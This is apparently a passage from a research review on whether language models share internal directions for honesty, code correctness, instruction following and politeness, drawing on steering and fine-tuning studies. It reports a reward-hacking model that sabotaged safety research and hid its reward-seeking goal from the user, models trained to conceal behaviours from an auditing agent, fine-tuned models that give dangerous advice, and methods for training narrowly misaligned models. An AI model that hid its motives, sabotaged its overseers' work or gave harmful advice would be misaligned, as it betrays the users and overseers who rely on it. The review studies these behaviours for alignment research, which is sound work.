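The strongest evidence for a general honesty direction that affects behaviour comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review, and the person affected asks about it. The model wrote its own replies under two system prompts that differed only in a final instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. They then fitted a logistic regression to the average hidden state of each reply, which gave a direction u and a boundary m between honest and dishonest states.

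Steering usually adds the same vector at every token. Herbster and colleagues also tried two selective methods, which leave a token alone if its reading ρ = h · u is already on the honest side. If ρ is below m, the first method moves the reading to a target value t that is typical of honest replies:

h′ = h + (t − ρ)u

The second moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u

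With α = 1, this reflects the state to the same distance on the honest side, so tokens close to the boundary hardly move.

When a prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to deflect, steering raised its honesty score from about 23 to between 62 and 77 out of 100. The score under an honest prompt was 93. The researchers then used the same direction in four settings that were not used to compute it. The first was MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise say is true. The second was *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors must deceive the rest of the crew to win, and the researchers steered only the impostors. The third was AuditBench, a set of models trained to hide a particular behaviour, which an investigating AI agent tries to uncover. The fourth was a model that developed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice.

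| Setting | Measure | No steering | Target method | Reflection method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty | 54% | 81% | 76% |
| *Among Us* | Games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Emergent misalignment | Honesty on MASK | 46% | 79% | 75% |

On AuditBench, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91% of cases with steering and 42 to 44% without it. The results on MASK and *Among Us* also held in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

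These effects are much larger than those Ying and colleagues found, and differences between the experiments may explain why. Ying and colleagues computed directions mostly from true and false statements and measured knowledge, whereas Herbster and colleagues computed theirs from the model's own honest and evasive replies and measured whether it deceives. A direction for conduct may have more general effects than a direction for truth. The results also depended heavily on the choice of examples and layer, so another honesty direction might not work as well.

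Part of the effect could come from damage to the model. With the target method, judges preferred the steered Llama's answers to ordinary requests over the original model's in only about 9% of comparisons, when 50% would mean no loss of quality. An impostor can also lose by playing badly, so the 95% in *Among Us* may overstate the gain in honesty. The reflection method's 80% is more trustworthy, because judges preferred its answers to ordinary requests in about 42% of comparisons.

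The only evidence of how the honesty direction affects other behaviour comes from the misaligned model. Training on the financial advice had raised its share of misaligned answers to open questions from 0 to 41%. Steering towards honesty reduced this to 24% with the target method and 21% with the reflection method. It also raised the model's honesty on MASK to 79% and 75% respectively, above the 56% it scored before the bad training. Steering therefore more than restored the model's honesty but reversed only about half of the rise in misaligned answers, which suggests that honesty and the rest of the model's good behaviour share some, but not all, of their representation.

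## Directions for code correctness, instruction following and politeness

Herbster and colleagues applied one honesty direction in settings that were not used to compute it. Research on code correctness, instruction following and politeness has mostly been narrower. A typical study finds a direction for one of these norms and measures its effect on that same norm, which leaves open whether the norms share a direction. A few studies provide evidence on this question by measuring a second norm while steering along the direction for the first. Others test a direction on new material from its own domain, and a direction that fails there is a poor candidate for a general norm-following direction.

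### Directions from passing and failing programs

Researchers can label code by whether it passes its tests, without asking anyone to judge it. They have a model write several solutions to each problem, then compare the hidden states for passing and failing solutions. The comparison has to be between solutions to the same problem, because otherwise most passing solutions would come from easy problems and the resulting direction would separate easy problems from hard ones.

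*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes one version of the method. The model reads a problem and a candidate solution, and the researchers record its hidden state at the last token before it gives a verdict. For every problem with both a passing and a failing candidate, they subtract one candidate's hidden state from the other's. The first principal component of these differences is the correctness direction, and they choose its sign so that passing programs tend to score higher.

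Other studies record the hidden state before the model writes anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-4B predicted from the end of the prompt whether the model's program would pass. Its AUROC was 0.842 after controlling for prompt length, which alone gave 0.657. But all the model's attempts at a problem share the same hidden state at that point, so the probe can only distinguish between problems and may mostly measure how hard they are.

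### Steering breaks code more easily than it repairs it

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) makes the strongest claim for a single direction. It reports that a one-dimensional subspace controls code correctness in the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. On short Python problems, adding the direction raised the share solved at the first attempt by up to 15.6% in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one. Subtracting it lowered the share by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

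The direction therefore influences what these models write, but it may not represent correctness itself, since a direction for complete, well-formatted functions would also raise the pass rate. The results cover only code, so they do not show whether the direction also makes a model more honest or polite.

Results in other models were worse. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for relevant features in Gemma-2-2B at the last token of the prompt. They compared how often each feature was active before correct and incorrect programs, then steered with the feature that had the largest difference, 22 percentage points. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs (matching 11 of 272) and broke 14.66% of the right ones (matching 17 of 116), so the steered model solved fewer problems overall.

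Tahimic and Cheng also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write this direction into the hidden state. That broke 84% of the working programs, compared with 19% when they did the same with an irrelevant feature. They conclude that the direction is necessary for correct code. But the damaged model often produced only comments or nothing, which suggests that it had lost the ability to write code of any quality.

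In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) steered DiffuCoder-7B. This is a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Without steering, 43% of its programs passed. Steering in random directions left the rate unchanged, steering towards passing programs lowered it to 39%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 30%. They point out that one failing program may need a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm. Steering in a single direction can damage many programs, but it is hard to see how it could supply a different repair for each. The result does not directly contradict the gains in Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token after another.

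### Correctness, confidence and formatting

A model tends to be more confident in programs that work, so a correctness direction could just measure confidence. Miglani and colleagues compared a correctness probe with confidence scores on attempts at the same problem. In DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, while a score based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens reached 0.838. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe reached 0.677 and the probability of the finished program reached 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 19 problems, but neither result suggests that the hidden state contains much information about correctness that the output probabilities lack.

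They also tested whether the probe relied on style by making small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=, which can break a program while barely changing its appearance. The probe still separated passing from failing versions, with an AUROC of 0.67 on one set of problems and 0.69 on another. This is good evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, but the probe could be detecting the model's confidence, because a wrong operator is usually also a less probable one.

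Formatting is a bigger concern for the sparse autoencoder features. Tahimic and Cheng found that their best feature for predicting correct code responded to formatting tokens, so it classified neat programs that did not work as correct. They still argue that models detect errors reliably, because their best error feature had an F1 score of 0.821, against 0.504 for the feature for correct code. F1 combines the share of flagged programs that are wrong with the share of wrong programs that the feature flags.

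By the counts above, about 70% of the programs were wrong. Flagging every program as wrong would then give an F1 of 0.82 for errors, and approving every program would give 0.46 for correct code. The error feature is therefore no better than flagging everything, and the feature for correct code is slightly better than approving everything. Both had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

One result hints at a link between code correctness and evaluation in general, but only in two of six diffusion models. Miglani and colleagues checked which words their correctness directions make more or less likely. In those two models, which belong to the same family, the direction was strongly related to words such as "wrong" and "incorrect". In the other four, the relation was about as weak as for a random direction, although the probes worked comparably well. If code correctness lay on the same axis as the verdicts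 that Liga and colleagues studied, the relation to these words should be common across models.

Even correct answers to ordinary questions do not share one direction. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared several question-answering tests and found cosines of 0.04 to 0.31 between the directions from two tests of factual knowledge. A direction for choosing the most plausible end of a sentence was roughly perpendicular or opposed to them, and probes transferred to or from that task ranked answers in reverse. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one set of questions scored 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several sets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91, much as it did for the kinds of lying that Ying and colleagues studied. These tests did not include programs, so nobody has shown whether a direction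 for working code separates true statements from false ones.

### Working code and secure code

"Code quality" covers at least three standards: whether a program works, whether an attacker can exploit it, and whether it is readable. Readability appears in the studies above only as a confound. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) directly compares correctness and security within one model.

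Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten answers to each of many programming tasks, and an automatic analyser marked them as secure or vulnerable. For each attention head, Yan and Yao computed a security direction for each of five types of vulnerability, using secure and vulnerable answers to the same prompt. They also computed a correctness direction by subtracting the average for broken programs from the average for working ones. They used only secure programs for this, so that differences in security would not affect the correctness direction.

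The two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine, averaged over all 1,024 heads, was between −0.16 and 0.08 for every type of vulnerability. If both directions reflected a single axis for good code, their cosine should have been clearly positive.

Yan and Yao then steered the model on new tasks, first with the security direction alone and then with both directions.

| Vulnerability | No steering: vulnerable / correct | Security direction: vulnerable / correct | Both directions: vulnerable / correct |
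|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 33% / 73% | 27% / 54% | 30% / 61% |
| Web pages that run an attacker's script | 55% / 90% | 18% / 78% | 4% / 82% |
| Input that the program runs as code | 51% / 26% | 33% / 10% | 37% / 28% |
| Failure to check a server's certificate | 6% / 41% | 8% / 61% | 8% / 61% |
| Loading of data that can carry out commands | 65% / 59% | 20% / 55% | 0% / 94% |

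The security direction made code less correct for four of the five types. Separate directions for security and correctness explain why it did not improve correctness, but the losses could come from general damage caused by steering. The effects are also uncertain, because each type had only 51 to 70 test tasks and Yan and Yao used those same tasks to choose the best steering strength.

More surprisingly, adding the correctness direction also made code more secure. Vulnerability fell from 18% to 4% for web pages and from 20% to 0% for loading data. Yan and Yao suggest that the correctness direction contains a small part of the security direction, but the cosines between the two at the relevant heads were slightly negative in both cases, which does not support this. Later layers may instead turn a change along the correctness direction into both effects. Something similar may have happened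 when Luikham steered along nearly perpendicular directions for instructed and spontaneous lies.

Neither direction has been tested on honesty, politeness or instruction following. This gap is especially notable for security, because training on insecure code made GPT-4o recommend poison. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) confirms that a security vector can make a model prefer the secure of two code options, but its other tests measure only whether programs are secure and work correctly.

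### Vectors for single instructions

Instruction following is the norm that a model should meet the standards a user sets, such as answering in lower case. A direction for it could represent either a particular standard or the model's general tendency to meet whatever standard the user sets.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for particular standards. They ran a model on a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", then on the same request with an added instruction to answer in JSON. The vector is the difference between the two hidden states at the last token, averaged over many requests. They then shifted every hidden state along this vector until its component in that direction matched the typical value when the instruction is present. Herbster and colleagues later used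 this target method for honesty.

In four models, the vectors raised compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt did not contain the instruction. When the prompt contained it, steering noticeably raised compliance further in two of the four models. Steering gave similar control over length and the use of particular words.

These vectors mostly represent the output the user wants. The JSON vector made opening braces more likely, and the vector for answers in Urdu made words such as "Pakistan" more likely. The vectors might still share a component that represents readiness to comply. But each vector comes from comparing a prompt that contains an instruction with one that does not, so a shared component could equally represent the presence of an instruction.

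### Predicting whether a model will comply

A better way to find a general compliance direction is to give the same instruction in every example and compare the cases where the model followed it with those where it did not. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* They paired five kinds of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with a set sentence, with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé. A program checked whether each answer followed the instruction, and they trained a probe to predict the result from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

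| Model | AUROC on new tasks | AUROC on a new kind of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The probes did not transfer to unseen kinds of instruction. Heo and colleagues suspected that training on four kinds was too few, but an experiment with 25 kinds gave similar results. They infer that the models have no global instruction-following dimension. This is one of the clearest pieces of evidence against a general direction within a single norm domain, although a direction might exist that probes of this type cannot find.

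The probes' success on new tasks may overstate what they detected. Some kinds of instruction were easier than others. Phi-3, for example, always succeeded at using a keyword a set number of times. A probe that detected only the kind of instruction could therefore predict success on new tasks but would fail on a new kind of instruction, which matches the results in the table. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also moved the hidden state along the compliance direction more than making the instruction easier did.

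Steering along a direction fitted to all five kinds raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, while steering along random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers did not measure whether steering also made the model more honest or improved its code.

Part of the difficulty may be that instructions act through several layers together rather than through one direction at one layer. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, copied hidden states from the end of an instruction into a run that contained only the question. In OLMo-2 models, copying two layers' states together helped the model find the right answer more than the two layers' separate effects combined. Steering at a single layer, the usual method, could therefore miss most of an instruction's influence.

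A model also should not obey every request. Work on refusal suggests that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to decline it, so here too a model's behaviour can differ from its judgment.

### Politeness among the persona vectors

Most evidence on politeness comes from persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers write a description of a character trait, such as rudeness, malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and prompt the model to show the trait in some replies and its opposite in others. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations in the two sets of replies.

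In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. Any links between these traits may therefore come from human writing and not from safety training, as Hoffman's explanation would predict.

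The study also found a possible link between rudeness and malice. In a two-dimensional map of the distances between vectors, the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel during training, while the sycophantic vector stayed close to where it began. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the evil and impolite representations may be intertwined. However, this kind of map doesn't show the cosine similarity between vectors, and the two traits overlap by definition, since the evil character is cruel and the impolite one is rude or hostile. To separate them, researchers would need examples of polite malice, such as a friendly reply that helps a swindler, and of rude but decent help.

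Later training on polite example answers weakened only the impolite vector's effect on the model's replies. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened at the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons of better and worse answers. Training can therefore weaken the impolite vector's effect without weakening the evil vector's, which is hard to explain if a single axis controls both rudeness and malice. The main experiments scored each vector only on its own trait, so they did not measure whether the impolite vector made the model more malicious.

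Low cosines between traits would not rule out a shared direction. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final vector for the same trait, yet they could produce that trait in the finished model. High cosines can also mislead. *PERSONA* (2026) compared vectors for many personality traits and found strongly negative cosines between opposites, as expected, but a positive one between nervous and careless, even though only carelessness breaks a norm. The paper attributes this to the two traits often occurring together in text.

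### Politeness against honesty

Research on sycophancy suggests that pushing a model towards politeness can make it less honest, contrary to what the one-axis view implies. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that Shah and colleagues found more agreeable personas to be more sycophantic, with correlations of up to 0.87. In the paper's own experiments, steering two models towards critical roles reduced sycophancy, even though the vectors were not designed to do so. Sycophancy fell as the steering strength increased, up to the chosen setting. An agreeable manner may therefore work against honest disagreement, even though both are forms of good conduct.

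Steering against sycophancy can also remove honest agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented both sides of each issue to the model. On balanced opinion questions, steering cut agreement with one side by 92% and with the other by 75%. Agreement with well-established facts fell by 20%. A test that showed the model only the wrong side would have missed this loss and made the direction look far more specific to sycophancy than it was.

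*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports much more selective control. In three models, separate directions changed agreement with a mistaken user, agreement with a correct user, and flattery, each with little effect on the other two. This study also measured agreement with a correct user, so a missing control cannot explain the difference in results. The choice of examples may explain it, because a direction computed only from mistaken agreement may also capture agreement in general unless the contrasting examples separate the two.

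The degree of overlap also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two directions had a cosine of 0.84, and each steered the other behaviour about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion direction moved sycophancy about opinions over a range of 59 percentage points, while the fact direction moved it over only 19. Since two forms of sycophancy can share a direction in one model and have largely separate directions in another, a result on code correctness and politeness from one model may not hold for others.

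### Side effects of steering towards anything

Benchmarks that measure the side effects of steering come closest to comparing norm domains. *SteeringSafety* reports several cases in which improving one kind of conduct harmed another. Steering one model against answers that conflict with the information in the prompt made it easier to talk into harmful answers, much more biased and less accurate about everyday morality. Steering that weakened refusal also made sycophancy worse, which is consistent with a shared direction, but it did not consistently make models more toxic.

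Steering can also harm good conduct without targeting a representation of norms. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. The 500 target concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features and were not chosen as norms. They measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. In general, the more clearly a steered model expressed the target concept, the more its other abilities suffered. No method that edits hidden states expressed the target better than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects.

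If steering a model with a rudeness vector makes it less truthful, the cause may only be the strength of the steering. A fair test would compare the effect with that of a vector for an unrelated subject that disrupts the model's fluency equally.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that steering can make answers much less relevant and coherent than prompting does. They computed vectors for 50 behaviours at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from capital letters and double spacing to conscientiousness, deception and imitations of Marie Curie. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. Many steered models no longer answered the question, and such responses are weak evidence about a model's politeness or honesty.

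### A full table of effects for one model

No published study seems to have computed directions for honesty, code correctness, instruction following and politeness at one layer of one model and tested each on all four. Much of the material for such a study already exists for Llama-3.1-8B. Yan and Yao computed its directions for working and secure code, Bas and Novak computed its vectors for formatting and character traits, and Pandey compared its attention heads for sycophancy and false statements.

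The experiment would start with matched examples in each domain, such as a polite and a rude reply with the same content, or a working and a broken program that differ in one operator. The researchers would train a probe on each domain and apply it to the others, which gives a table of four rows and four columns. A second table would hold the effects of steering:

E(i, j) = change in conduct j after steering along the direction for domain i

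Conduct here means whether the model's own programs pass tests, whether its output passes a format checker, whether it admits mistakes under pressure, and whether readers find its replies polite. A separate table of the model's verdicts on other people's honesty, code and manners would show whether its judgments follow the same pattern.

The views make different predictions about the steering table. If all four directions work only through one common axis, and the pushes are small enough for effects to add up, then

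E(i, j) = a(i) · b(j)

where a(i) is how far direction i moves the model along the axis and b(j) is how strongly conduct j responds. Every row is then a multiple of every other. Suppose that the honesty direction raises honesty by 20 points and politeness by 10, and the politeness direction raises honesty by 8. One axis predicts that the politeness direction raises politeness by 8 × 10 / 20 = 4 points. If it raises politeness by 25 instead, most of its effect comes from something specific to politeness. The separate-norms view predicts that only the four entries on the diagonal differ from zero.

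The table would also need comparison rows: a direction for pleasant and unpleasant events that involve no norm, a direction for an unrelated subject that reduces fluency by the same amount, and several random directions. Estimating each of the four directions twice, from separate halves of the examples, would show how much agreement is possible given the noise. It would also be worth repeating the work in a second family of models, because Gemma and Llama represent two kinds of sycophancy so differently.

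## Training on one kind of bad behaviour and testing on others

Researchers have filled in parts of a similar table with fine-tuning experiments, though no one has filled in such a table by steering. They train a model to break one norm and then count how often it breaks others. If the one-axis view is right, the model should break all the other norms more often.

### Insecure code and eight questions

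*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the insecure-code experiment. In one training example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the system change the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks.

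The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party, how to make money quickly and what to do about boredom. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not be counted as misaligned.

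GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after the training and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models gave almost none. The retrained GPT-4o also did worse than the control models on a benchmark of ethical choices in social situations and on one that tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. It was also more likely to deceive. The tests covered harm, honesty and ethical decisions, but not politeness, the readability of code or obedience to harmless rules.

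### The same code for a legitimate purpose

Betley and colleagues compared these models with several controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance to teach a class about them.

The second control is more informative because the model learned to write the same code in both cases, and only the request differed. A programmer does nothing wrong by giving a teacher the flawed example they asked for, but betrays a stranger by secretly adding the same flaw to their project. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as the content of its messages.

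If poor code were enough to make a model malicious, the teaching examples should have had the same effect. The norm that the training broke is closer to honesty or care for the user than to code quality, so the spread to poisonous advice is a smaller generalisation than the phrase "from bad code to murder" suggests. Nobody has run the corresponding experiment with code that is merely clumsy.

As a third control, Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The latter complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, even though they volunteered harmful advice. Models can therefore break either norm, refusing harmful requests or not volunteering harmful advice, while largely keeping the other, which is difficult to reconcile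 with a single axis for all good conduct.

### Bad advice, cheating and bad taste

Training on other kinds of bad data also causes bad behaviour beyond the training topic. Edward Turner and colleagues wrote datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. One example wrongly tells a parent whose child has swallowed bleach that the remedy is three tablespoons of vinegar. Betley and colleagues report that training on these datasets led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. Researchers at OpenAI found a similar effect after training models on wrong answers about law, education, careers and car maintenance.

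Bad advice is both false and dangerous, so these results cannot show which of the two faults spreads. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, differs because it need not hurt any user. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who co-wrote the insecure-code paper, described a reward-hacking experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks in a realistic training process. When the researchers later had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the project. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned in private that it wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. The experiment tested loyalty to the task and honesty about motives, two norms fairly close to not cheating.

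Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained several models on unpopular preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers harm and deceive no one, but the models still became misaligned. Further experiments identified the preferences' unpopularity as the cause, so training on ordinary statements of taste does not have this effect.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. After training on the unpopular preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 after training on crude answers about excrement. These experiments are the closest to training a model on bad manners.

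| Training data | What the examples break | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Security, and honesty with the user | 20% in GPT-4o, about 50% in GPT-4.1 |
| The same code, requested for a legitimate purpose | Nothing | No comparable effect |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Accuracy, and care for the user | Up to 40% |
| Unpopular tastes | Taste | 5.9% |
| Crude answers about excrement | Decorum | 4.5% |

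The rates come from different models, so only large differences between them are informative. Gupta and colleagues note that their two figures are close to the 4.0% that another team measured after training on insecure code. They conclude that harmless changes to the training data can produce misalignment. Another possible explanation is that taste and decorum are also norms, and that training a model to break them has a weak effect on whether it follows others. Woodruff's finding about unpopularity and the absence of misalignment after training on secure code both favour this explanation, because they suggest that not all retraining causes misalignment.

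However, a model can become misaligned even when its training data contains no broken norms. In another experiment that Evans described, his team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer, which together fit only Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views. It could have inferred who was speaking, which would explain the result without an axis of good and bad conduct. The same explanation may apply to the person who likes bad recorder music.

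### Which norms fail together

A single misalignment rate does not show which norms a model has started to break. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with about 400 prompts for each. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets, one dataset at a time, and removed test prompts on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts, and these controls showed almost no change.

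They report each change as a share of the room for things to get worse. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 70% gives a shift of 0.4. The table shows shifts for five of the eight behaviours, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Average of all eight | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy | Abusive content | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
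|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of these models broke several norms after being trained to break one, but to very different degrees. Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive but otherwise hardly changed. The shift somewhat exaggerates this change, because the models already deceived in 46 to 70% of the test cases before training. From a starting rate of 60%, a shift of 0.43 means a rise to 77%. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method could reach only part of its unusual architecture, so the model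 may still be susceptible.

The choice of training data also affected which norms failed. Averaged over the models, training on bad answers to mathematics problems produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions but shifted deception by 0.31. Insecure code also produced no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Under the formula for a single axis, E(i, j) = a(i) · b(j), every dataset should affect the eight behaviours in the same proportions, so the same behaviour should always change most. Deception changed most in nine of the 13 datasets. The four exceptions do not refute the formula, because it holds only for small changes within one model and these results are averages over several, but they fit the mixed view better.

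Two models with the same score on the original questions can also be misaligned in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of retrained models with identical scores, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where the two models were furthest apart. Measurement noise alone would produce a difference of 0.07. In many of these pairs, the two models were retrained from different base models, which accounts for some of the difference.

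The benchmark does not measure politeness or code quality. Its test for abusive content comes closest to measuring politeness, but it mostly checks whether a model will write insults or hate speech on request, and a model can refuse and still be curt. Obedience to harmless rules, such as a length limit or a required format, is covered by only one of three tests of general ability. The average score on those three tests changed by less than two percentage points in six of the eight models. A large loss of obedience in those six is therefore unlikely, which counts somewhat against the one-axis view, although a gain on another test could have offset a moderate loss. None of the experiments in this section tested whether a model trained on bad medical advice writes worse code.

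### Spread that weakens with distance

How far the bad behaviour spreads also varies with the prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 real user requests that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before retraining, they measured how far each request lay from the average training prompt in the model's hidden states. They then trained the models on insecure code or on one of the three advice datasets and scored the answers for malice.

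Models gave less malicious answers to requests that were further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 before the bad training, so the distant requests were not simply harder to answer badly. This suggests that the effect of bad training on behaviour varies between requests. Li and colleagues also found that converting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, weakens the effect.

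The figure of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual answers are, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 requests at a time and reported the layer with the best result. For the advice datasets, requests that left the model more freedom in how to answer also tended to lie closer to the training data, so this freedom could explain part of the pattern. It could not do so for insecure code, where freedom and closeness to the training data were not related in this way.

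### Forcing a model to misbehave in one domain only

Training a model on bad medical advice usually makes it behave badly in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that it is possible to make a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise decent, though training on the bad advice alone does not produce one. They also note that experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, so it is not obvious in advance that training would lead to the general solution rather than the narrow one.

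In the team's early experiments, mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce models that gave bad advice only about medicine. Models still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the researchers added enough good advice to prevent this, the models gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so they had hardly learned the task.

What worked was a penalty on changed behaviour elsewhere. The researchers wrote parallel questions and answers on other subjects, such as finance, and trained the model to minimise

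L = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ · KL

KL divergence measures how far the retrained model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's, here on the non-medical examples. It is 0 if nothing has changed. The number λ sets how heavily the training penalizes any change. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Without the penalty, it gave bad medical advice about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to the general questions about 40% of the time.

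The team then compared the two solutions in several ways:

- **Loss.** The general solution fitted the medical training data better, and did so with a smaller change to the model. This held even when the researchers rescaled the narrow solution to its best size.
- **Robustness.** They replaced each set of learned weights x with x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy, where y is noise perpendicular to x. For any amount of noise ε, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.
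- **Stability.** When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the same medical data, it became generally misaligned.
- **Influence on pretraining text.** The general solution had more influence than the narrow one on the kind of text from which models first learn.

It is odd that a model which is bad at everything should fit medical data better than a specialist. One explanation that the researchers consider is that the specialist has to recognise which questions are medical, and the loss punishes confident mistakes severely. Suppose that a narrow model recognises 98 of 100 medical questions and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on those, but only 0.01 on the two it misses. Its average loss is

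−(0.98 × ln 0.9 + 0.02 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.20

A general model that gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85 on every question has a loss of −ln 0.85 ≈ 0.16. Its overall loss is lower, although it is less confident on 98 of the questions. The hypothesis is plausible for a question about jaw pain, which could be medical or dental, but most medical questions are easy to recognise.

This explanation also assumes that a small change can make the model behave badly in general. If recklessness in medicine, hostility to humans and admiration for dictators had entirely separate representations, becoming bad at everything would require many changes, and the narrow solution would be smaller. Instead, the general solution was smaller and more robust, and its effect on the model's predictions of pretraining text suggests that it was already useful before anyone trained the model to misbehave. This is among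 the best behavioural evidence for a pre-existing general representation.

The same experiment refutes a strict one-axis view. The researchers added a single vector to the hidden state that made the model give bad medical advice but left its general answers unchanged. The model can therefore misbehave narrowly, although ordinary training does not produce this result.

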